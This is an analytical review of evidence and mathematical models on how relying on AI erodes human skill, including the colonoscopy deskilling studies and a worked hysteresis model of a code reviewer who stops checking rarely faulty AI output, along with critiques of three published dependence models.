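The study closest to AI review concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors still did some procedures without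 it. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

This rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how many the doctors miss, so it is not an exact measure of unaided detection. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. A busier clinic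 with different patients could find fewer adenomas even if no doctor lost skill.

The study also cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort. It has no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, and shorter times would have been an obvious sign of less careful inspection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That explanation is mainly about effort, despite the word "deskilling" in the paper's title. They also cite an experiment with mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

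Lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. The doctors did only 18 percent fewer unaided procedures in the second period than in the first. The unaided share of their work fell much further, from 100 to 47 percent, and in the standard equation skill depends on that share. If skill depends instead on the number of unaided cases, three months with nearly as many as before should have done little harm.

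In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable detector may pay less attention to scanning each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was helping. They fear that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

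A much longer study found no decline in detection without AI. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched cases. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients at the start improved even in procedures without AI, while those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. The editorial contrasts this with a fall "especially among less experienced endoscopists" in Poland, although all the Polish doctors were highly experienced. Okumura's study was observational and the team included developers of the AI, so it can't settle the matter alone, but it shows that routine exposure to AI does not always weaken unaided detection.

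Reviews from 2026 leave the question open. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and lists time trends, changes in patients and the season as other possible explanations. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no gain or loss in skill. Caosun and Aral are more confident that skill is declining. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, published in 2026, that reports a gradual dulling of judgement called "intuition rust".

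### Skills people never acquired

Several studies that writers cite as evidence of skill loss are about people who were still learning. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with a programming library that was new to them, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The groups were assigned at random and took the same quiz, so a change in cases can't explain the gap. But the engineers had no skill with the library to lose, so the trial shows that the AI group learned less and doesn't show whether experts forget.

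According to Singh and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among high-school students. Students with an AI tutor that had no safeguards solved more problems while they could use it, but after it was taken away, they scored lower than classmates who had never had it. Caosun and Aral cite another study in which students who had learned with ChatGPT retained less after 45 days. We can't tell from a single later score whether those students initially learned less or forgot faster.

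Frigerio and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help with mathematics and reading improved performance at the time but could reduce it afterwards. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation than skill decay, because people do not usually lose such skills during a short experiment. Frigerio and colleagues caution that these short-term effects do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

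An engineer who learned her trade before the AI agent arrived can lose her skill at finding faults and perhaps recover it, while a colleague who joined later may never have had that skill. If both detect 20 percent of faults today, the standard equation treats them identically because it doesn't account for what either could do before. If lost skill comes back faster than new skill develops, the equation will underestimate how quickly the first engineer improves or overestimate how quickly the second does.

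### Does reviewing keep the ability to review?

The standard equation treats all undelegated work as practice, but modellers disagree about what counts as practice. Caosun and Aral count only work done without AI. Krakauer also counts reconstructing and verifying AI output, but not simply accepting it. Singh and colleagues count deeper review, hands-on work and cases that the AI passes to a person. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, skill grows with the effort a worker puts in.

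If only unaided work counts as practice, an engineer who reads every line but writes no code will still lose her skill, even if she is paid a bonus for careful reading. If careful checking also counts, anything that keeps her willing to check helps preserve her skill. Clicking "approve" without reading is unlikely to help under any of these accounts. Gan and Gan warn that requiring human clicks or counting hours of training does not show that anyone has learned anything.

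The evidence that the ability to find errors fades without practice is indirect. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. But the study was observational, and it tested flying an aircraft rather than finding someone else's mistakes.

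Experiments on decision-making are somewhat closer to review work. Frigerio and colleagues cite work in which AI explanations helped people learn when they had to reach the decision themselves. When the AI gave a recommendation, people made better decisions at the time but learned less. A reviewer usually receives the AI's finished answer, which is more like a recommendation than an explanation.

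According to *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions by hand preserved their learning, while those who delegated passively did not. Caosun and Aral, however, say the engaged users did better than the delegators but still worse than the group without AI. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more engaged ones may have been keener to learn from the start.

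None of these studies had people review AI work for months, with varying amounts of care, and then tested how many errors they could find alone. Gan and Gan conclude that no existing evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided detection. It is therefore still an assumption in the models that reviewing maintains the ability to review.

Even if careful checking counts as practice, it is less useful practice when the AI is reliable. If one change in 200 is faulty, the engineer could read carefully for a year and see only about a dozen faults, and if she misses one she may never find out.

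The model by Singh and colleagues includes this effect, with a worker who learns from a mixture of seeing the AI work and taking over when it fails. At the learning and erosion rates in their numerical example, the firm must involve the worker in 57 percent of the workflow to keep her skill steady when the AI fails 45 percent of the time. That share rises to 92 percent when the AI fails 5 percent of the time, and to 98 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time.

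This steep rise depends on the assumption that the worker learns from the AI's failures. If the worker learned only from watching the AI work, the required involvement would be the same at every failure rate. Whether a diligent reviewer of a nearly perfect AI keeps her skill may therefore depend on how much she learns from reading correct code.

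## A worked model of the passage from unwilling to unable

A reviewer's skill affects whether checking is worth her effort, and checking in turn affects her skill. A model of these two effects is simple enough to work through by hand but still shows hysteresis. The version below is an invented illustration that has not been fitted to data, so its thresholds show how the mechanism works but do not predict when a real reviewer would stop checking.

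### Two rules and five numbers

The reviewer handles short pieces of AI work, one after another. A careful check costs her $1 in time and trouble, and each error she finds is worth $50 to her. Her effort threshold at an AI error rate of e is therefore

s* = c / (e · b) = 0.02 / e

The reviewer checks everything if her skill s is at least s*, and nothing otherwise. She knows the error rate, but when deciding whether to check, she ignores the practice that checking gives her. Yin and colleagues let the chance of detecting an error rise with effort, but here effort is all or nothing, and the chance of detection equals her skill.

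Skill follows the second rule, with time t in months:

ds/dt = 0.05 · (0.9 − s) while she checks
ds/dt = 0.05 · (0.1 − s) while she does not

The reviewer's unaided detection rate rises toward a ceiling of 90 percent with full practice and falls toward a floor of 10 percent without practice. Each month, it closes about 5 percent of the remaining gap in either direction. Frigerio and colleagues use the same form, with a single rate for learning and forgetting.

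At an error rate of 10 percent, her effort threshold is 20 percent. A check by a fully practised reviewer is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × $50, or $4.50, so she checks, which keeps her skill at 90 percent.

### Stopping at 2.2 percent, resuming at 20

Suppose the AI slowly improves. The value of a check falls to $2.25 at an error rate of 5 percent and to $1.35 at 3 percent. She still checks everything and still finds 90 percent of errors, so her performance doesn't show that she is close to stopping. When the error rate falls below 2.2 percent, a check is worth less than $1. She stops, and her skill starts to fall towards 10 percent.

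Now suppose the AI slowly gets worse again after she has reached the floor. At a 3 percent error rate, where she used to check, a check is worth only 15 cents. At 10 percent it is worth 50 cents. She resumes checking only when the error rate rises above 20 percent.

| AI error rate | Effort threshold | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2% | Above 90% | Dependent, whatever her starting skill |
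| 5% | 40% | Skilled if she starts at 40% or higher, otherwise dependent |
| 10% | 20% | Skilled if she starts at 20% or higher, otherwise dependent |
| Above 20% | Below 10% | Skilled, whatever her starting skill |

At error rates between 2.2 and 20 percent, both states are stable, and which one a reviewer reaches depends on which side of the effort threshold they start. At an error rate of 10 percent, a reviewer who starts with 21 percent detection rises to 90 percent, while one who starts at 19 percent falls to 10 percent.

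The rate at which she resumes is nine times the rate at which she stops because the ceiling is nine times the floor. The cost of a check and the reward for a find do not affect this ratio. Doubling the reward halves both rates, to 1.1 and 10 percent.

The lower her skill falls without practice, the wider the gap. If it fell below 2 percent, a check would be worth less than $1 even if every piece of AI work had an error, so no error rate could get her to start checking again. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a similar progression in cells, for a protein that promotes its own activation. The cell's response to a signal rises and falls smoothly without this feedback, but becomes irreversible when the feedback is strong enough.

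### One history with a 42-month deadline

Suppose the error rate has been 10 percent for years, and then a new version of the AI cuts it to 2 percent overnight. A check is now worth 90 cents to the reviewer, so she stops. After t months her skill is

s(t) = 0.1 + 0.8 · exp(−0.05t)

Later, another change to the AI puts the error rate back to 10 percent. Whether she resumes checking depends on when this happens.

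| Months at 2% errors | Unaided detection | Value of a check once errors return to 10% | Does she resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $4.50 | Yes |
| 12 | 54% | $2.70 | Yes |
| 24 | 34% | $1.70 | Yes |
| 36 | 23% | $1.16 | Yes |
| 48 | 17% | $0.86 | No |
| 60 | 14% | $0.70 | No |

Her skill reaches the 20 percent threshold after 20 · ln 8 months, or about 42. If the errors return before then, she starts checking again and her skill climbs back towards 90 percent. If they return later, she doesn't check, and her skill keeps falling. Suppose two reviewers have the same AI, pay and costs, but the errors return after 36 months for the first and after 48 for the second. In the long run, 1 percent of all the items the first reviewer handles get through with an error, compared with 10 percent for the second.

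The deadline depends on how high the AI's error rate rises. If it rises only to 5 percent, she needs a 40 percent detection rate to resume reviewing, and she has about 20 months. At 15 percent she has about 64 months, and above 20 percent there is no deadline. She must also learn of the change before the deadline, so if she takes six months to notice that errors are common again, they must return by month 36.

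The 42-month deadline is not an estimate for real reviewers, because it depends on the assumed decay rate and floor. At the assumed rate, the skill she can lose has a half-life of about 14 months, and the deadline is three half-lives. With the 48-day half-life that Krakauer fitted for cognitive skills, the deadline would be less than five months. Lowering the floor to zero shortens the original 42 months to 30, and with a floor of 20 percent or more she always resumes.

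### Short and long excursions

Physicists and climate scientists have studied the same problem in general form. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) calls a temporary crossing of a threshold a safe overshoot if the system later returns to its original state, and an unsafe one if it ends up in a different state. By this definition, a period of 2 percent errors is a safe overshoot if it lasts up to 42 months.

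*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) gives a rule for how far slowly and smoothly changing conditions can exceed a threshold and still allow recovery. The maximum excess is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent beyond the threshold, so if the time doubles, the maximum falls to a quarter. In the paper's model of the Indian monsoon, rainfall recovers after the share of sunlight reflected by the region exceeds its threshold by 0.02 for 11 units of time, but not after it exceeds the threshold by 0.03 for 13.3 units.

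The reviewer's model has no such trade-off because her effort switches off completely. Once she has stopped, her skill falls just as fast at an error rate of 2 percent as at 0.1 percent, so only the length of the excursion matters.

Lambiotte used the population model to test a temporary advantage for AI, doubling the value of AI-assisted work for a while and then returning it to its old level. None of 20 simulated populations stayed with AI after an advantage lasting 15 units of time, 30 percent did after 16 units, and all did after 17. This critical duration is about three times the time constant of skill, compared with about two times for the single reviewer, whose time constant is 20 months. Part of the difference probably comes from the time AI use needs to spread through the population. That would also explain why slower forgetting helps the population less. Halving the speed of forgetting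 lengthened the population's critical duration from 16 units to 21, whereas it would double the single reviewer's deadline.

### Where incentive gives way to skill

In the first months at a 2 percent error rate, the reviewer's oversight is nominal only because she has too little incentive to review carefully. After about 14 months, her unaided detection rate falls below 50 percent. From then on she would miss most errors even if she tried, so her oversight is nominal for lack of skill as well.

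At an error rate of 2 percent, checking would not be worth her while even with her old skill, so from month 14 she is both unwilling and unable to review. The 50 percent line for inability is a matter of choice, because skill declines smoothly. An organisation that needs its reviewers to find 70 percent of errors would put the start of inability at about month 6.

If the errors return in month 30, she has an incentive to check carefully again and does so, but at first she finds only 28 percent of them. Lack of skill is now the only reason her oversight is nominal, and it remains nominal until practice rebuilds that skill.

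If frequent errors return in month 48, she is still unwilling to check, because she is now unable to find enough of them. A check would be worth $4.50 with her old skill, but it is worth 86 cents with her present skill. In month 1, she was unwilling because errors were rare.

The only change at month 42 is in how she would respond if the errors came back. The change isn't visible, because she has been approving work unread for years and her skill has almost stopped falling.

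### What the trap needs

A reviewer is in the trap when she does not check but would if she still had her old skill. In this model, the trap arises only if the return to effort rises with skill, disuse erodes skill, and the effort threshold lies between the floor and the ceiling.

If the return to effort did not depend on skill, lost skill could not put her off checking. Suppose her employer could see whether she had read an item carefully and paid her $1.50 each time she had. She would check at any level of skill, and checking would bring her back to 90 percent. Similarly, Huang and Vishnoi's model has only one stable state when they hold the share of delegated work fixed, so that it cannot respond to skill. Some models assume that people put in more effort as their skill falls, which works against the trap.

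*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* gives another reason why effort might rise with skill. In one of its examples, a unit of a worker's effort adds a unit of output if the AI has failed and nothing if it has succeeded. The AI fails 10 percent of the time, and effort is worthwhile only if each unit is expected to add more than 0.2 units of output. A low-skilled worker cannot tell when the AI has failed, so she expects to add only 0.1 and does nothing. A skilled worker recognises the failures and works only on those, adding a full unit of output with each unit of effort. When failures are rare, only the skilled worker makes an effort, so only she gets practice. The paper finds that this can split a population into a skilled and an unskilled group. If everyone is equally good at recognising failures, skills instead cluster around a single level.

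The reviewer in the worked model cannot tell before checking which items contain errors. If she could, skill would also reduce the number of items she needed to check, and the return to her effort would rise even faster with skill.

If her skill did not erode, she would stop reviewing when the error rate fell below 2.2 percent and resume as soon as it rose above that level. With erosion, her past practice affects whether she reviews only when the effort threshold lies between the floor and the ceiling. Even a fully practised reviewer stops if the threshold is above the ceiling, and even a completely unpractised one starts if it is below the floor.

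Nobody has measured a reviewer's floor, ceiling and effort threshold together, so the values for many real reviewers may be outside the range in which the trap can exist.

### When effort fades gradually

The reviewer's all-or-nothing choice makes the trap as large as it can be with these numbers. Suppose instead that she checks half of all items when a check just breaks even, more when it is worth more, and fewer when it is worth less. If a is the share of items she checks, her skill moves towards 0.1 + 0.8a. There can then be two stable states only if, at some skill level, one extra percentage point of skill makes her check more than 1.25 percentage points more of the items. If her response is weaker than that everywhere, a small loss of skill reduces her practice too little to make the loss last.

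The table uses a standard S-shaped curve for her effort. The first column gives the gain per check at which she checks 88 percent of items. With a loss of the same size, she checks 12 percent.

| Gain or loss per check | Error rates with two stable states |
|---|---|
| $0 (all or nothing) | 2.2% to 20% |
| $0.20 | 3.0% to 10.6% |
| $0.50 | 3.6% to 5.2% |
| $0.80 or more | None |

With the 20-cent curve, the trap still exists at an error rate of 10 percent, but the deadline moves from 42 months to about 60. With the 50-cent curve, she still loses most of her skill at an error rate of 2 percent, but she recovers it, however far it has fallen, once the rate returns to 10 percent.

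A similar trade-off applies to genes that promote their own activity. *Numerical Reliability of Logistic Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2026) shows that the more sharply such a gene responds, the less feedback it needs to have two stable states. For the reviewer, the feedback is stronger when practice can raise her skill further above its floor. If practice could raise it by only 40 percentage points instead of 80, her effort would have to respond twice as steeply for there to be two stable states.

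When effort changes gradually, there can also be a warning before the threshold. Near a smooth threshold, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Ritchie and colleagues describe how this slowing should make the system's fluctuations larger and more persistent, and researchers have looked for these changes in climate records and lake sediments. A reviewer whose effort changes gradually would, near the threshold, take longer than usual to recover her skill after a holiday. In the all-or-nothing model, she recovers at the same speed until she stops.

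The limited evidence suggests that people adjust their effort by degrees. Dell'Acqua's recruiters reduced their effort but didn't stop, and only Lijo's AI reviewer switched almost completely. If human reviewers behave more like the recruiters, the range of error rates at which a trap exists is probably much narrower than 2.2 to 20 percent, and there may be no trap at all.

### What chance does to the boundary

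Random behaviour also weakens the trap. Suppose that on one item in ten the reviewer acts against her own interest, checking out of curiosity when she would normally skip, or skipping out of haste when she would normally check. The extra checks raise her floor to 18 percent, and the extra skips lower her ceiling to 82 percent. Both states are then stable only when the error rate is between 2.4 and 11.1 percent.

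Lambiotte found the same narrowing in the simulated population. With almost no random choices, both states are stable when AI-assisted work is worth between 32 and 100 percent of an expert's unaided work. If 2 percent of decisions are random, the range shrinks to 48 to 82 percent. In the simplified version of the model by Frigerio and colleagues, two stable states exist only if the strength of the feedback from lost skill, minus the loss in value when many people produce similar AI-assisted work, is more than eight times a scaled rate of random switching.

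Chance events can also change a reviewer's skill directly. Examples are taking a course, covering for the AI during an outage, and spending months on other duties. At an error rate of 10 percent, a dependent reviewer needs to gain only 10 percentage points of skill to cross the boundary, while a skilled one would have to lose 70, so random shocks are more likely to cause recovery than collapse. At 3 percent, the dependent reviewer needs to gain 57 points and the skilled one has to lose only 23, so collapse is more likely. The two distances are equal at an error rate of 4 percent.

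With such shocks, the chance of recovery declines over a period of time instead of ending at a fixed 42-month deadline. The skilled state is also less secure than in the simple model. Krakauer notes that random shocks can eventually push a competent person across the boundary even if conditions stay the same, although this may take a long time on average.

### Light review as practice

In the model so far, a reviewer who stops checking carefully gets no practice. A real reviewer might still skim the summaries or write some of the work herself. If this gives her an eighth as much practice as full checking, her floor rises from 10 to 20 percent, and the trap at a 10 percent error rate disappears. If it gives her half as much, she resumes checking once the error rate rises above 4 percent, and hysteresis remains only at error rates between 2.2 and 4 percent.

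This would matter in programming. Singh and colleagues report that, as of 2026, AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. Suppose an engineer with the reviewer's costs and skills writes a quarter of her code by hand and approves the rest unread. If writing code maintains her ability to find faults as well as checking does, her floor is 30 percent, and she would resume checking at an error rate of about 6.7 percent instead of 20 percent. If writing does little for that ability, her floor stays close to 10 percent.

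Because errors are rare, careful checking could also give her less practice than the model assumes. If that lowered her ceiling from 90 to 60 percent, she would stop checking at an error rate of 3.3 percent instead of 2.2, but she would still resume at 20 percent.

The model also makes relearning easy once a reviewer practises. If her employer required her to check carefully when her skill was at the floor, her skill would at first rise as fast as it fell when she first stopped checking carefully. In models where relearning depends on remaining skill, such as Park and colleagues', recovery from a very low level would start much more slowly.

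## Three published models with a skilled and a dependent outcome

The reviewer in the worked model checked either everything or nothing. Three mathematical models from 2026 let people delegate to varying degrees, and in each, two people with the same AI can still end up one skilled and the other dependent. In the equations below, s is skill, p is delegation and k is the decay rate, as before, and q is the AI's skill. All but k range from 0 to 1. The papers use different letters.

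### Delegation that follows performance

Huang and Vishnoi model a person who faces many similar tasks. She does some herself, leaves the rest to an AI, and gets feedback on both. Her skill and her delegation then change together:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) · [(1 − p)(1 − s) − k · p · s]

dp/dt = κ · p(1 − p) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − q)²]

The skill equation is the version of the standard one in which learning requires some existing skill. In the delegation equation, (1 − s)² is the average loss on work she does herself, and (1 − q)² is the average loss on work the AI does. She increases how much she delegates while the AI's average loss is lower than hers, and reduces it while the AI's loss is higher. The constant κ sets how fast she adjusts, and the factor p(1 − p) makes her adjust slowest when she delegates almost nothing or almost everything.

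The model has two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Between them lies one point where neither quantity changes:

s = q, p = (1 − q) / (1 − q + k · q)

Mathematicians call such a point a saddle. Starting points on one curve, the basin boundary, lead to the saddle, and all others lead to one of the two stable states. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary rises from no skill and no delegation to full skill and full delegation without ever falling. A person who delegates less than the boundary value for her skill ends up skilled, and one who delegates more ends up dependent. A beginner therefore ends up skilled only if she delegates very little.

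With a decay rate of 2, the saddle is at a delegation of about 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5, and about 0.05 when it is 0.9. Someone exactly as good as the AI can therefore leave almost a third of her work to the weaker AI and still become an expert, but only about a twentieth to the stronger one. She starts to delegate less only after she outperforms the AI. The higher her skill, the more she loses from disuse relative to what she gains from practice, so a small amount of delegation is enough to stop her improving.

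A reviewer with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 percent of her work moves to full skill with the weaker AI and to full dependence with the stronger one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, a better AI never raises the boundary, and that anyone who delegates at all and has less than full skill would end up dependent with a good enough AI. If the AI keeps improving, the boundary can also move past a person who was on the skilled side and still learning.

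The person's early results don't show that her skill will later decline. Take a learner with a skill of 0.4 who leaves 30 percent of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5, with κ set to 3. Delegating immediately cuts her average loss from 0.36 to about 0.33. Her skill rises for a while, to about 0.43, because she still does most of the work. But the AI is still better than she is, so she keeps delegating more, and her skill starts to fall. She eventually delegates everything, and her loss equals the AI's, 0.25, whereas without the AI it would have fallen towards zero.

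Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage of delegating is always gone by the time she would have matched the AI through practice. That would have taken about 0.7 units of the model's time in this example. With an AI of skill 0.9 it would have taken about 11, so the advantage can last much longer. An employer comparing her output before and after the AI arrived could see an improvement throughout that period.

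With the better AI, the final loss in output is also small, 0.01 instead of zero. This outcome is still bad for oversight, because a reviewer with no skill catches none of the remaining errors. It would be a good trade-off only if nothing mattered except the AI's average quality.

Both outcomes persisted when Huang and Vishnoi varied the equations by adding random noise to the delegation decision, splitting skill into two parts, or changing how steeply losses rise with errors, although they checked most of these variants by simulation rather than proof. More people end up dependent when they overestimate the AI. Dependent people keep some skill if they learn from the AI's output. If that learning is half as strong as the decay, a person who delegates everything to an AI of skill 0.9 keeps a skill of 0.3. The feedback disappears only if the AI's performance depends entirely on the user's own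 skill, because a person who gets worse then has no reason to delegate more.

The model shows clear path dependence, but it has no fixed thresholds for collapse and recovery. The skilled and dependent outcomes both remain stable at every AI skill level between 0 and 1. A dependent person starts to delegate less only when the AI becomes less skilled than she now is, so the longer she has delegated, the worse the AI must become before she cuts back.

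### A loop in the availability of the tool

Krakauer's model has the clearest hysteresis loop of the three. It covers tools in general, from maps to language models, and the outside condition that changes is availability, a, which runs from 0 for a tool that is never at hand to 1 for one that always is. Skill follows the standard equation:

ds/dt = r(1 − p)(M − s) − k · p · s

With Krakauer's baseline values, r and M equal 1, k equals 1.2, and delegation follows

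dp/dt = 3a · T · (1 − p) − (1.1 − a) · p, where T = 1 / (1 + exp(12(s − 0.5)))

T is the temptation to use the tool. It is close to 0 for a skilled person and close to 1 for an unskilled one, and it changes quite sharply around a skill of 0.5. The last term describes how people give up the tool, which they do quickly when it is scarce and slowly when it is always available.

| Availability | Skill in the skilled state | Skill in the dependent state |
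|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | No such state |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | No such state | 0.04 |

If a well-trained person's tool slowly becomes easier to get, her skill is still about 0.9 when availability reaches 0.87, and she delegates only about 8 percent of her work. Just above that level, the skilled state disappears, and her skill falls to about 0.07. If the tool then becomes harder to get, her skill rises only to 0.19 at an availability of 0.6 and to a little over 0.4 at 0.38. She returns to nearly full skill only when availability drops below 0.38.

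The same two numbers describe the effect of prior learning. In Krakauer's model, when people delegate 5 percent of their work at the start, the untrained end up dependent if availability exceeds about 0.38, and the well trained if it exceeds about 0.87. The numbers match because a person without skill falls into the dependent state as soon as that state exists, while a fully trained person stays in the skilled state for as long as it exists. Between the two numbers, the outcome depends on how much the person had already learned. Krakauer gives the example of two people with the same calculator. The one who mastered arithmetic before getting it can still calculate by hand decades later, while the other never learns to.

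The ceiling M stands for transparency, the fraction of a tool's working that a user can reconstruct in her own mind. If M is below about 0.5, practice cannot raise her skill past the point where temptation sets in, so the skilled state disappears and even an expert loses her skill. Krakauer uses this to explain why satellite navigation harms people's sense of direction and maps do not. For language models, the paper's assumed values imply a ceiling of about 0.75 when users reconstruct and verify the output, and practically zero when they just accept it. Krakauer estimated these values because there were no data to calculate them from.

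Transparency in this sense probably doesn't limit a reviewer. She learns to find faults by reading code, and code can be readable even if nobody understands the AI that wrote it. The ceiling applies to all practice in the model because Krakauer considers only people who always work with the tool, but an engineer can also practise on code written without AI.

An extension of the model shows that skill can be worse without hysteresis. When Krakauer adds a cost of acquiring and keeping skill, the two thresholds move towards lower availability and closer together. Above a certain cost they merge and the hysteresis loop disappears. Skill then falls smoothly as the tool becomes more available, but it is lower at every level of availability, and earlier training no longer protects anyone.

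The evidence for the separate parts of the model is stronger than the evidence for the loop. Krakauer cites experiments in which people remembered less when they expected to be able to look things up, and in which using the internet for some questions made people more likely to use it for others. The support for the two stable states is only indirect, mainly descriptions of pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and so prefer the autopilot. The comparison of the collapse thresholds with real cases is weaker still, because it places automation-dependent airline pilots at the untrained end of the curve, although airline pilots are among the most thoroughly trained workers.

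To test the model directly, Krakauer proposes making a tool more available to a single group of people until their unaided skill collapses, then making it less available and recording when the skill returns. If the model is right, the skill should return only when the tool is much less available than it was at the collapse. Nobody has yet run this experiment on reviewers of AI.

### A threshold that comes from the simulation

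Park and colleagues make the strongest claims about AI, including a critical level of AI capability and an "irreversible" dependency beyond it. Their equations are

ds/dt = r(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − k · p · s

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · [γ(q − s) + δ · P]

The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets a person with no skill begin to learn. P is the average delegation of everyone else. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate, and γ and δ are the respective strengths of these two effects.

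As in the model by Huang and Vishnoi, full skill without delegation and no skill with full delegation are both stable, and a saddle lies between them. The skilled state remains stable for every AI capability below 1. At 1, where the AI matches a perfect human, the saddle merges with the skilled state and destroys it. The equations therefore show no qualitative change at the paper's critical level of about 0.85.

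That number comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps. Each person delegates or practises at random, in proportion to p, and random noise disturbs both skill and delegation. The AI is unavailable in one step out of 20 on average. Park and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each level of AI capability and looked for the level at which average skill drops fastest. Average skill stayed above 0.80 for capabilities below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. With other parameter values, the steepest drop came at a capability between about 0.82 and 0.92.

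Park and colleagues explain that noise pushes people across the basin boundary before the skilled state disappears. The critical level is therefore the level at which the boundary is close enough for noise of a particular size to push people across it during a run of a particular length. Elsewhere in their supplement, they state that the equations have the same threshold, which contradicts their analysis of the stable states.

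Noise may not be the main reason. Every simulated person starts with a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.1. At an AI capability of 0.85 and the paper's baseline rates, the saddle in the equations lies at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 0.09. A person who starts with less skill and more delegation than that moves toward dependence even without noise. The comparison is only approximate, because the simulation includes outages and a limit on the AI's scope that the equations lack. Still, a population that started with a skill of 0.95 could well have had a different critical level.

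### What the calibration can support

Park and colleagues describe the model as calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. In each field they took one reported decline and calculated the decay rate that would produce it. For example, a 21 percent decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 per week. One adjustable number can always reproduce one observation, so the good fit is no evidence that the equation is right. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also see support in the equation's fit across such different fields, even though a straight line through the start and end points in each field would fit just as well.

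The declines themselves are also questionable:

- The education figure of 17 percent comes from the high-school study by Bastani and colleagues, which showed reduced learning and not the loss of a skill.
- The medical figure is the fall in growths found during colonoscopy at the four Polish centres. Park and colleagues justify their formula by describing three months of continuous AI assistance, but the doctors did almost half of their procedures without AI in that period.
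- For navigation, the source is a correlation of −0.68 between use of satellite navigation and spatial memory. The authors turn this into a decline of about 30 percent, although a correlation does not show how large a decline is.
- For aviation, 38 percent of pilots failed certain awareness tasks in a simulator, which the authors read as a 38 percent loss of capability.

The aviation figure depends on two assumptions, that almost every pilot would once have passed and that failures rise in proportion to lost ability. The second can be false even if the first is true. Suppose pilots' scores on a test average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 70. About 2 percent fail. If the average drops to 71.5, about 38 percent fail, even though the average has fallen by only about a tenth.

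The paper's main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues use the share of each country's population that is online as a stand-in for delegation, and fit the skill equation to 102 national averages from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters shared by all countries, the equation accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation. Two rival models fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 parameters, so the equation scores better on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

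The fit is respectable, but it does not test the part of the model that produces two stable states. Park and colleagues supplied internet use as an external input, so delegation does not respond to skill, and without that response the model has only one stable state. Internet use is also a poor measure of how much mathematics students leave to machines, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. PISA tests a new group of teenagers each time, so a falling average does not mean that anyone forgot anything. Park and colleagues concede that the data cannot establish a cause. They also write that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

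To measure the capability of real AI models, the paper divides each model's score on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by an expert human's score, capping each ratio at 1. The average is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, the last model in the table. The paper concludes that AI passed the critical level with GPT-4 in March 2023. That conclusion is sensitive to a single exam, because a lower published estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its average to 0.83.

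The table ends in April 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, but their scores on this measure can hardly go any higher. Once a model reaches the maximum on all four tests, its capability is 1, and the equations have no skilled state and predict that everyone who uses the model will become fully dependent. This result is probably a sign that exam scores are a bad substitute for q, which has to measure how well the AI does the particular work that a person would otherwise do or check.

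### Setting delegation to zero

We can test a claim of irreversible loss by removing the AI and checking whether skill recovers in the equations. In the table, a person with a skill of 0.9 delegates everything until her skill is almost gone, then stops delegating completely. Each model has its own unit of time, so only numbers within the same row are comparable. The row for Huang and Vishnoi's model uses a decay rate of 2, and the other two rows use baseline values.

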